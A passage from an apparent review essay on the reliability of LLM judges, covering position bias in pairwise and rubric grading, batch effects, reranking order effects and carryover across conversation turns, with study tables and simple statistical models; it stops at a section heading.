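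To save money, researchers often read a judge's verdict from the probabilities of its first token instead of letting it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this method overstated position bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges would have started their answers with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict on those pairs produced a verdict for whichever response came first. The method could change the measured bias by 42 points, although in most conditions it changed the judge's accuracy by less than one point.

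### When the responses are close

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks, in more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, so chance doesn't explain most of their reversals. The direction of a judge's bias could change with the task. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second slot on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The length of the prompt and the responses was only weakly related to position bias.

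The quality gap between the responses mattered much more, with judges more consistent when the gap was larger. But part of this relationship comes from how the gap was measured. Shi and colleagues used the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and counted every contradictory pair as half a win. A judge that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs can't give any model a win rate above 80%, so less consistent judges will seem to face smaller gaps.

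A comparison by Norman and colleagues supports the same conclusion and avoids this problem. They tested model judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers and on which most of the judges were less accurate. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but they also got about 96% of JudgeBench right, so the better response was presumably clear to them.

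A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's answers on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdicts were consistent, so about a third of those verdicts were errors. They agreed on 47–51% of the pairs where their verdicts were inconsistent, but that range is not very informative about the judges, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

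### Newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first on MT-Bench differed from an even split. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, and this may have made those judges look more biased than they are in normal use.

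*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from the language models of 2026. None of the five language models it tested had a position bias by its criteria, but eight typed decision models, which return a decision rather than a written answer, did.

A single order can't reveal how biased a judge is. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why with a simple model. Let $d$ be the judge's preference for A on the log-odds scale and $b$ its bias towards the first slot. Then

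$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = d + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{B first}} = d - b,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds that the judge picks A. Suppose it picks A with a probability of 80% when A comes first and 40% when B does. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so $d$ is 0.49 and $b$ is 0.90. Without the bias, the judge would pick A about 62% of the time. From the 80% alone, nobody could tell how much was due to the response and how much to its place. On a set of news summaries, the method detected systematic order effects in the verdicts of model judges. The model gives each judge one fixed bias, though, and Vardasbi and colleagues' results suggest that the bias can vary from pair to pair.

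### Near-identical summaries and the option of a tie

The bias is still large when the responses are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, each in about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges, none of them among the newest models, then compared every pair of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs.

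The direction of the bias depended largely on where the article appeared in the prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked each slot in both orders.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
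| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when the article came last. Saying that such a judge generally prefers early or late responses would be misleading.

Letting judges declare a tie, with no other change, increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight cases. It should have helped if, as Zarei and colleagues think, judges fall back on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. But the option also creates a new kind of disagreement, in which a judge chooses a winner in one order and a tie in the other. When the article came first, the option cut GPT-5-mini's reversals of winner from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%, but the model declared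 a tie in only one order on another 26.4%, so its total disagreement rose to 39.2%. In the same setup, DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8% even though it almost never declared a tie, so merely offering the option changed its other verdicts.

The tie option worked better when the judges assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. This combination cut disagreement by 44–65% compared with separate criteria alone, but that was a weak baseline because asking about each criterion separately had usually increased disagreement. The combination still did better than the original question about overall quality in seven of the eight cases. Much of the improvement came from judges not choosing a winner, since they declared a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9–29%. Ties may be the right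 answer for near-identical summaries, but Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to check them against.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

Instructing a model judge to avoid position bias can make the bias worse. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports tests in which eight models chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. With other labels, the same instruction had different effects. Replacing ordered labels with arbitrary ones such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it.

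Nobody knows why the instruction backfired. One guess is that a judge leaning towards the second slot tries to correct for a first-slot bias it doesn't have, because much of the writing about judges describes that bias. Xu and colleagues found that telling rubric judges to ignore the order of the score levels left their bias at 99% of its original strength. The swap test is therefore worth rerunning after adding such an instruction.

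### One answer and a list of scores

A judge that grades a single response against a rubric can still show position bias, because it chooses from a list of score levels. Xu and colleagues measured this bias by showing each five-level rubric in ten orders, so that every level appeared twice in every place. A judge that responded only to the content would choose each place 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the places at close to even rates. Most of the judges were more biased with two or nine levels than with three or five.

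When a prompt asked Qwen3.5-9B to score several criteria, moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Averaging a judge's scores over a few orders gives most of the benefit of averaging over ten. Xu and colleagues measured how well judges' scores correlated with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten balanced orders, and five gave 87%, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The full improvement was modest, raising the correlation by at most 0.083, and was clearest for the judges with the strongest position bias. Averaging can cancel position bias but not other differences between a judge's scores and human ratings.

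Small changes in scores can still affect which response wins. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, switching from the usual rubric order to an average over ten orders changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. Winners changed even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any average bias. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since a single order mostly gives whole-number scores and averaging gives finer ones.

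### Ranked lists

With three or more candidates, a set of reorderings replaces the single swap. Shi and colleagues tested lists of three, placing each candidate in each position once, and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same winner every time. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 for pairs to 0.68 for lists of three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline is expected because three verdicts must agree instead of two.

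For longer lists, another common measure is how often items from each place in the prompt reach the top of the ranking. If a list of 25 is shown in random orders and the judge has no position bias, the item in each place should reach the top five 20% of the time. A program that picked five items at random would also produce these even rates, so they don't show that a judge ranks well.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found something close to this in practice. They had three small models rank films and books for users, showing the models each list in 20 random orders. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films. The third column is the share of film pairs that two rankings of the same list put in the same order, calculated from the reported rank correlations. Random rankings would give 50%.

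| Method | Relevant film in the top five | Pairs in the same order | Exposure by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no correction | 55.6% | 82% | Favours later places |
| Combine three shuffled rankings | 54.8% | 87% | Less uneven |
| STELLA, a statistical correction | 59.2% | 56% | Flatter |
| Pick the top film, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 56.3% | 91% | Flatter |

STELLA evened out exposure and most often put a relevant film in the top five, yet two of its rankings of the same list agreed on barely more pairs than chance. A user might still get a good recommendation, but if someone used the list to decide which of two job applicants is better, the answer would depend heavily on how the list was shuffled. The last method combined flatter exposure with stable rankings but needed 25 requests for each list. Bito and colleagues tested only small, older models, though the distinction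 between even exposure and consistent preferences applies to any ranker.

### Why this isn't fatigue

Neither fatigue nor a longer context can explain why a verdict changes in a swap test, because the judge has done no earlier work and both prompts are the same length. A rubric judge can favour the last level even when it grades only one answer. Bito and colleagues read each ranking from the model's probabilities instead of having it write a list, so the model had not already filled earlier places in the ranking.

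The order of criteria is a partial exception. A judge that writes six scores in one response is working through a short batch, so later scores could depend on earlier ones. Fatigue is still unlikely to explain an order effect here, because the judge may have written only a few single-digit scores by that point. Carryover from those scores is a more plausible explanation.

Position bias can look like fatigue in a long run of comparisons. Suppose a judge recognises the better response in 70% of pairs and picks the first response in the rest. If the better response always comes first in the first half of the run and always comes last in the second half, the judge's accuracy will fall from 100% to 70%, even if it handles every pair in a fresh context. Randomising the order within each pair removes this decline.

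## Experiments in which judges grade many items in one prompt

A swap test changes only the order of two responses, whereas a new batch can also change the other items graded alongside a given item. The student's science answer that Qwen3-4B graded differently from batch to batch comes from an experiment that measured how often grades changed between batches.

### The same items in new batches

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. Models rated social-media comments for harm on five levels, graded short science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and guessed the star rating of Yelp reviews. A cut-off turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was fully correct or whether a review gave at least four stars. Each model rated every item alone and then in batches of 25. The researchers randomly divided the items into batches three times, so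 each item appeared in three different batches.

Almost any edit to a prompt changes a few answers, so the researchers also tested minor edits, renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction while keeping the batch the same. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in a new random batch and, after the slash, the percentage that changed after the most disruptive minor edit.

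| Model | Harm | Short answers | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 / 6.2 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 / 4.4 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2 / 6.5 | 15.6 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 / 3.8 | 9.1 / 2.8 | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 / 5.5 | 10.3 / 4.7 | not run |
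| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4 / 2.6 | 5.9 / 1.8 | not run |
| GLM-4 32B | 11.1 / 3.2 | 10.6 / 4.3 | not run |

In the harm and short-answer tasks, grading the same items in a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions by models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 6–15% by those with 14 to 32 billion. The short-answer decisions changed even though the prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own.

Decisions changed much less often for star ratings, at 3–4%. The number of stars changed for 16–21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off. The task is also easier. AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.96 for stars and between 0.72 and 0.83 for the other two tasks. On harm and short answers, decisions changed for 14–38% of the items the model was unsure about when it graded them alone,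 but still for 6–21% of the items it was sure about.

Batching can still change the decisions of larger models. In the Qwen3 family, it changed 24.0% of decisions at 1.7 billion parameters, 12.9% at 4 billion and 12.8% at 8 billion. Renaming the labels changed 24.2%, 3.2% and 1.1% of single-item decisions at the same sizes. A model can therefore be almost unaffected by a trivial edit and still be influenced by neighbouring items.

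When judges graded five items per prompt, 9–16% of their decisions differed from those they made on single items. With fifty items per prompt, 12–23% differed. Accumulated work is probably not the main cause, since a batch ten times as long should then have changed far more decisions.

Batching can also make a judge stricter or more lenient overall. Gemma 4 E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 9B flagged 48% both ways. In an earlier sample, batching lowered Gemma's share of flagged comments from 58% to 35% among comments that targeted a race, but raised GLM's from 49% to 55%. Single-item verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though. Xie and Alanwar compared them with the majority verdict from fifteen batches. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed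 items.

### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes an item's slot, its neighbours (the membership) and their order all at once. To separate their effects, the researchers built batches that changed only some of them. The last column gives the results for Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three original sets of batches.

| Change to the batch | New order | New slot | New neighbours | Decisions changed |
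|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the neighbours only | Yes | No | No | 9.3% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | Yes | Yes | No | 12.8% |
| Bring in new neighbours | Yes | No | Yes | 13.0% |
| Draw a new random batch | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14.9% |

Shuffling the whole batch leaves only its membership unchanged, so the effect of membership is 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points. The effect of the slot is likewise 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come mostly from the order of the neighbours, with some from numerical noise and a small interaction between slot and membership. The 9.3% in the first row underestimates the order effect because it covers only five slots, including the unusually steady first slot, and because four of the 24 neighbours stayed in place.

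Across the five smaller models on harm and short answers, order accounted for 62–80% of the changed decisions, slot for 5–17% and membership for 0–14%. If a model became steadily stricter or more lenient from slot to slot, regardless of the neighbouring items, the effect would appear in the slot component. That component also includes cases where the same slot raises one item's grade and lowers another's, so uniform drift can explain only part of that 5–17%.

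Fatigue might instead make late verdicts more erratic. When the researchers shuffled only the neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed in slot 1, compared with 9.9–11.8% in slots 7, 13, 19 and 25. Accumulating fatigue should produce a clear rise between slot 7 and slot 25, but the figures for those four slots lie within two points of each other. The jump after slot 1 fits carryover better, since the first verdict is the only one the model writes without earlier verdicts in its context. These figures measure how stable the verdicts are, so they don't rule out a decline in accuracy.

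### Editing the list of verdicts

Xie and Alanwar sought to separate the influence of the neighbouring items' texts from that of the earlier verdicts. They stopped the model just before it graded a target item in slot 13 or 25, replaced part of the context with material from another batch, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next grade. When they replaced nothing, this procedure reproduced 97.8–99.5% of the original verdicts.

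| Edit before the target's verdict | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, texts kept | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch, verdicts kept | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Model's own earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbours got alone | 2–12% |

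Both routes matter, and so does the content of the earlier verdicts. Fatigue can't explain these changes, because the target stays in the same position, after the same number of verdicts.

Replacing both parts together changed fewer decisions than the two separate replacements did in total, and in seven of ten combinations it changed fewer than either one alone. This is likely because replacing only one part leaves verdicts that no longer match the texts. The model was often less certain in these mismatched contexts, so the separate replacements may overstate how much each part matters in an ordinary batch.

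A moderation system for Chinese video comments provides evidence about the effect of the other texts in a batch, separate from the effect of earlier verdicts. It used Jev 1.13, a closed model that sees the whole batch but answers for each item separately, so earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. Grading 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% of its decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another. Running the same batches twice changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

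### Why accuracy hardly moves

The small losses of accuracy that Pipal and colleagues found in most models are compatible with many changed decisions. Suppose a model makes 25 errors on 100 yes-or-no items in one set of batches and 25 errors in another. If it gets the same items wrong both times, no decision has changed. If the errors fall on entirely different items, 50 decisions have changed, and accuracy is still 75%. In general, the flip rate between conditions $A$ and $B$ is

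$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB},$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two error rates and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that are wrong in both.

Grading in batches instead of one item at a time changed the five smaller models' AUROC on harm and short answers by between −0.033 and +0.010. It raised the four larger models' AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057, but 8–15% of their decisions differed from one set of batches to the next. Someone who checked only AUROC would have concluded that batching improved the larger models' grading.

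A threshold model explains why small shifts in scores change so many decisions. Suppose each item has a hidden score, made up of a part that belongs to the item and a part that depends on the batch, and the judge says yes when the total exceeds a cut-off. Let $D$ be the batch's share of the variance in scores. If both parts follow bell curves and the cut-off is at the median, the flip rate between two random batches is

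$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}.$$

With $D = 0.01$, 4.5% of decisions change, and with $D = 0.10$, 14.4% do. Ten times the variance produces only about three times as many changed decisions, so even a tiny effect on scores changes a noticeable share of them. This is because only items near the cut-off can change, and the width of that zone depends on the typical size of a shift, which is the square root of its variance.

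AUROC changes much less. An AUROC that would be 0.80 without any batch influence falls to about 0.79 when the batch contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same human label.

The threshold model also predicted well how many items would get different decisions in different batches, which Xie and Alanwar hadn't used to fit it. Across six batches, 24.5–49.9% of items, depending on the model and task, didn't get the same decision every time, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 points. The predictions were less accurate across fifteen batches, which suggests that neighbours affect some items more than others, whereas the threshold model treats all items alike.

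Document order can also change search results when a model scores several documents in one prompt. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) compared five trained scorers whose ranking quality was within 0.010 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. They shuffled the candidate documents and kept those that scored above a threshold. The overlap between the sets kept under different orders was 0.66 for the least stable scorer and 0.84 for the most stable, where 1 means identical. The usual ranking measure depends only on the order of the top ten documents, so it can stay the same when different documents pass the threshold.

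*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) builds this dependence on the batch into its measure of relevance, which is the probability that the model judges a document relevant, averaged over all the batches in which it could appear. If that probability is $p$, two random batches disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a document judged relevant in 90% of batches, 18% of pairs of batches will therefore give conflicting verdicts.

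### Relevance grading near the end of a long list

The clearest decline towards the end of a batch appears in a study of search results, *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro scored passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. Each query had 90 passages, which the models scored one at a time, in batches of 30, or all at once. The table shows how well one round of scores separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, with 100 as a perfect score. Each cell gives the results for single passages, shuffled batches of 30 and shuffled batches of 90.

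| Model | Legal documents | Web passages | Covid research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20, 20, 14 | 34, 32, 22 | 63, 64, 53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 15, 14, 11 | 23, 19, 15 | 62, 56, 45 |
| Nova Pro | 15, 17, 13 | 25, 23, 19 | 62, 60, 46 |

Results were worse with 90 passages than with 30 in all nine comparisons, although the longest prompt, at about 24,000 words, was well within every model's limit. Korikov and colleagues then averaged the scores at each position over 15 random orders. Relevant passages scored higher than irrelevant ones throughout batches of 30, but the difference almost disappeared towards the end of batches of 90. Harder passages at the end can't explain this, because the order was random.

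Fatigue could produce this pattern, but so could a simpler fault, skipped passages. The prompt asked for a bare list of 90 scores in the order of the passages, with no label next to each score. If a model skips one passage, every later score is assigned to the wrong passage, and because the passages are in random order, those scores carry almost no information. A longer list gives the model more chances to skip one. Asking for a label with every score, as Xie and Alanwar did, would test this explanation. Fatigue also wouldn't explain why GPT-4o did worst in the middle of the list and recovered near the end.

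When Korikov and colleagues left the passages in the search engine's order and split the list into batches, scores could jump at the start of each new batch. Passages on either side of a split should be about equally relevant, so the new batch probably caused the jump. This looks like recovery after a rest, but a new batch removes both the accumulated work and any better passages that came earlier, which can themselves lower the scores of later ones.

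### Neighbours that set the standard

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, showed that documents early in a batch can affect the scores of later ones. They put the same documents, which human assessors had rated 2 out of 3 for relevance, after documents rated either 3 or 0. They ran 20 trials for each of ten search topics, with four or eight documents in each part of the batch. Earlier research had found that people score a document higher after a run of poor ones, an effect called threshold priming.

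GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 also gave the later documents lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones in every set-up. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so with four documents in each part, but showed no significant difference with four followed by eight. With eight followed by eight, it scored the later documents slightly higher after highly relevant ones, though the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.049$).

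These models are old, but the design is still useful because it separates carryover from workload. Both versions of a batch contain the same number of earlier documents, so fatigue should affect the later ones about equally. In practice, carryover could also be mistaken for fatigue. Search engines list their best results first, so a model that grades more harshly after seeing good documents will give lower scores further down the list.

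*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) tested how the immediately preceding verdict affects the next one in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two judges showed similar patterns.

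The design itself produces part of that gap. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 of the 30 proposals, whatever their order. After an acceptance, the judge would accept 19 of the other 29 proposals, compared with 20 of 29 after a rejection, which makes a gap of 3.4 points. The whole interval lies above this figure, so Gemini was probably less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one, but by closer to 3 points than 6. Economists found a similar effect, of up to 3.3 points, in asylum judges.

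Criteria within a single rubric can also affect each other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that checking all criteria in one prompt instead of separately lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Agreement between repeated runs also fell in seven of eight.

### Screening papers for systematic reviews

Researchers writing a systematic review must sort hundreds or thousands of abstracts into those worth reading and those to exclude. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models do this for five software engineering reviews, first one abstract at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

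The direction of the changes differed between reviews. The table gives the change in the share of papers included, in percentage points.

| Papers that belong in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more papers in reviews where few belonged and far fewer in the review where about half did. One possible reason is that a model tends to include a moderate share of the abstracts when it sees 20 together. But only one review had a balanced mix, so something else about that review could have caused the reversal.

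In the review with 3.5% relevant papers, batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it made more decisions worse than better. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and puts more weight on finding relevant papers than on leaving out irrelevant ones. With batching, the model included 29 relevant papers that it had excluded when it saw them alone. But 85 other decisions got worse: it excluded 13 relevant papers and included 72 irrelevant ones that it had judged correctly alone. Batching may still be worthwhile for a reviewer who mainly fears missing a paper.

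The figures for GPT-5-mini probably include considerable noise. When Hida and colleagues added one sentence about the expected share of relevant papers to the batched prompt, 0.9–9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions changed, while none of Llama's 6,642 did. They also used a single random order, so the results can't separate the effects of slot, order and batch membership.

Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested much larger batches. They had four models screen 790 references, 93 of them relevant, on stem cell treatment after a heart attack, and ran each batch size ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of the relevant references with all 790 in one prompt. GPT-5 found 97–99% in batches of 10 to 200, but failed to return a usable table at 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 85% with one reference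 per prompt to 98% with 200.

GPT-5 mini, in contrast, found 88% of the relevant references in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400. It may have missed more references late in the list, or the longer prompt may have made it worse from the first row. Fagerberg and colleagues report only averages for whole batches, which can't separate these explanations. They also kept the references in one fixed order, so even results broken down by position would mix the effect of position with the difficulty of the references.

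Comparing the early slots across batch sizes could still separate the two explanations. If the extra misses in batches of 400 are mostly among the references that moved to slots 201–400, position or accumulated work is a plausible cause. If the miss rate rises just as much among the first 200 references, which kept their slots, the cause is the longer prompt or the larger task.

### The missing test of a slope

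None of these studies reports how accuracy changes with an item's position in the prompt while the items and the mix of earlier verdicts stay the same. The study of research proposals comes close, since its judges saw the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. That gives 2,000 verdicts per judge in the first ten positions and 2,000 in the last ten, enough to detect a change of about 4 percentage points in the acceptance rate if the verdicts are roughly independent. But a lower acceptance rate wouldn't by itself show that the judging had got worse, so a test of quality would need items with known answers.

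An item's slot in a batch also determines both where its text appears in the prompt and how many verdicts the model writes before reaching it. An experimenter could separate the two by leaving the texts in place and asking for the verdicts in a different order. Xie and Alanwar did a small version of this. When they had the model answer the target first, 6–22% of decisions changed, but they did not report whether the answers became more accurate.

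Writing a list of single digits may also be too little work to reveal reduced effort. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, a model that reached slot 25 had written only 24 one-digit grades, with no written reasoning to shorten. Fagerberg and colleagues asked for a one-sentence reason with each decision, so comparing the length and detail of those reasons across rows would measure effort more directly.

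The other large gap is evidence on the strongest closed models. The detailed results on order, slot and batch membership come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Most of the closed models in these studies are small, cheap versions, and the larger ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. Fagerberg and colleagues measured how many relevant papers those two models found, but not how often a decision on one paper changed when the other papers in the batch changed. High accuracy leaves less room for such changes. If a model grades the same items in two different sets of batches and is wrong on 2% of them each time, at most 4% of its yes-or-no decisions can change. On ambiguous essays or comments, however, even a very strong model may disagree with human labels far more often, which leaves more room for changes.

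## Experiments in which judges grade items one after another in a conversation

An experimenter can write the earlier turns of a conversation, and so change the number of past verdicts while keeping the item the same. Temkit did this with 12 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered three yes-or-no questions, each with 21 test items: whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice.

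Each model judged every item ten times with no history and ten times after each kind of history. The histories were 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns long, and their answers were about 90% "no", about 90% "yes" or evenly balanced. These earlier answers were all correct, so the histories contained no mistakes for the models to imitate.

Earlier verdicts can make the next one more like them, which is called assimilation, or less like them, which is called contrast. A judge that has just failed ten essays might be more likely to fail the eleventh, or might rate it as good by comparison.

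### The size and direction of the shift

Temkit scored each condition by how much a model's answers differed from those it gave when it saw each item alone. The table gives the average scores in percentage points.

| Earlier answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −10.7 |
| Evenly balanced | −9.7 |
| Mostly "yes" | +4.9 |

The average of the three is about −5, which Temkit interprets as a five-point shift towards "no". On this interpretation, the models shifted towards whichever answer was more common in the history, and even a balanced history made them stricter.

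The direction of the effect is less certain than that, because the paper also defines the score as the change in the share of answers that match the majority answer in the conversation history. By that definition, −10.7 after mostly "no" turns means fewer "no" answers. One of the paper's examples fits this definition. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten runs when it saw the comment alone, but accepted it in all ten after ten mostly negative turns. The paper scores this change as −1.00.

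The code-review results suggest the same thing. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% when it saw the code alone, and a higher probability after both kinds of one-sided history. Its score on the same items after 50 balanced turns was −30 points. A "yes" rate that started near 13% can't fall by 30 points, so for this model at least, the minus signs seem to mean more approvals. If the score is defined this way throughout, "yes" answers rose by 10.7 points after mostly "no" histories and by only 4.9 after mostly "yes" ones, which would be a contrast effect on top of a general shift towards "yes".

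Temkit's summary has also changed. The project's code page calls the result "Assimilation, not contrast", whatever the right answer to the item. The later paper reports a shift of 5.1 points towards the history (assimilation) when the history leaned towards the right answer, but a shift of 11.0 points away from it when it leaned towards the wrong one.

However one reads the sign, mostly negative histories moved verdicts about 1.5 times as far as mostly positive ones. Average scores were furthest from zero for code review (−10.6) and much closer for comments (−3.0) and meals (−2.4). Larger models' verdicts usually moved less. The score was −3.8 for GPT-5.2 and −12.0 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

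Models' answers also shifted more on items they had answered inconsistently when each item was presented alone. The average score was −4.1 for items where a model had given the same answer in all ten of those runs, and −12.7 where its answers had split about 7 to 3 or more evenly. Overall, 15.3% of the most common answers changed when a conversation history preceded the item. Few items had mixed answers without a history, so random variation between runs probably explains only a minority of those changes.

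### Five turns and fifty

Verdicts shifted no more after 50 earlier turns than after 5, which is the important result for fatigue. The fitted slope was −0.005 percentage points per turn, or about a fifth of a point over the extra 45 turns. If the observations are independent, the data rule out an average change of more than about 2 points in either direction. There was also no significant trend in either mostly negative or mostly positive histories, so the flat average doesn't come from opposite trends cancelling out.

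Balanced histories are the closest of the three to a test of fatigue, because they add work without favouring an answer. Their effect grew by about 5 points between 5 and 50 turns ($p = 0.013$), which Temkit treats as too small to matter. The evidence for growth is weak because this was one of four such tests, but 5 points is half the average shift after balanced histories and would be worth checking in a larger experiment.

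In a follow-up that measured probabilities instead of answers, the shift in GPT-4.1 Nano was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. The shift in Llama 3.2 3B had not levelled off after 5 turns, so some models may keep changing for longer.

Another test replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 trivia questions and their answers, such as a question about the capital of France. The scores below are for the 21 code-review items.

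| Model | After 50 balanced verdicts | After 50 trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −30 | −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −45 | −18 |

For GPT-4.1 Nano, the shift after trivia wasn't statistically significant, although trivia should have produced the shift too if the number of completed turns caused it. Most of the shift seems to require earlier turns that were themselves judgements, but the test doesn't exclude an effect of workload, because trivia answers are easier and shorter than code reviews.

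Temkit also placed five "no" verdicts at the start or end of a 50-turn history, or spread them through it, and kept the other 45 turns balanced. The scores for the same two models were −36, −39 and −38, close to their average of about −38 after 50 balanced verdicts. The five "no" verdicts may therefore have had no effect, in which case their position couldn't matter. The paper instead takes the scores as evidence that any five one-sided verdicts are enough to have an effect.

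The experimenter supplied all these histories. In a further test, three small models judged the 21 items of each task in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own answers. When good and bad items alternated, the verdicts showed no significant drift ($r = -0.25$, $p = 0.28$), though with only 21 positions the test could have missed a moderate trend. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but a judge with no memory would show much the same rise.

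### How much weight the experiment can bear

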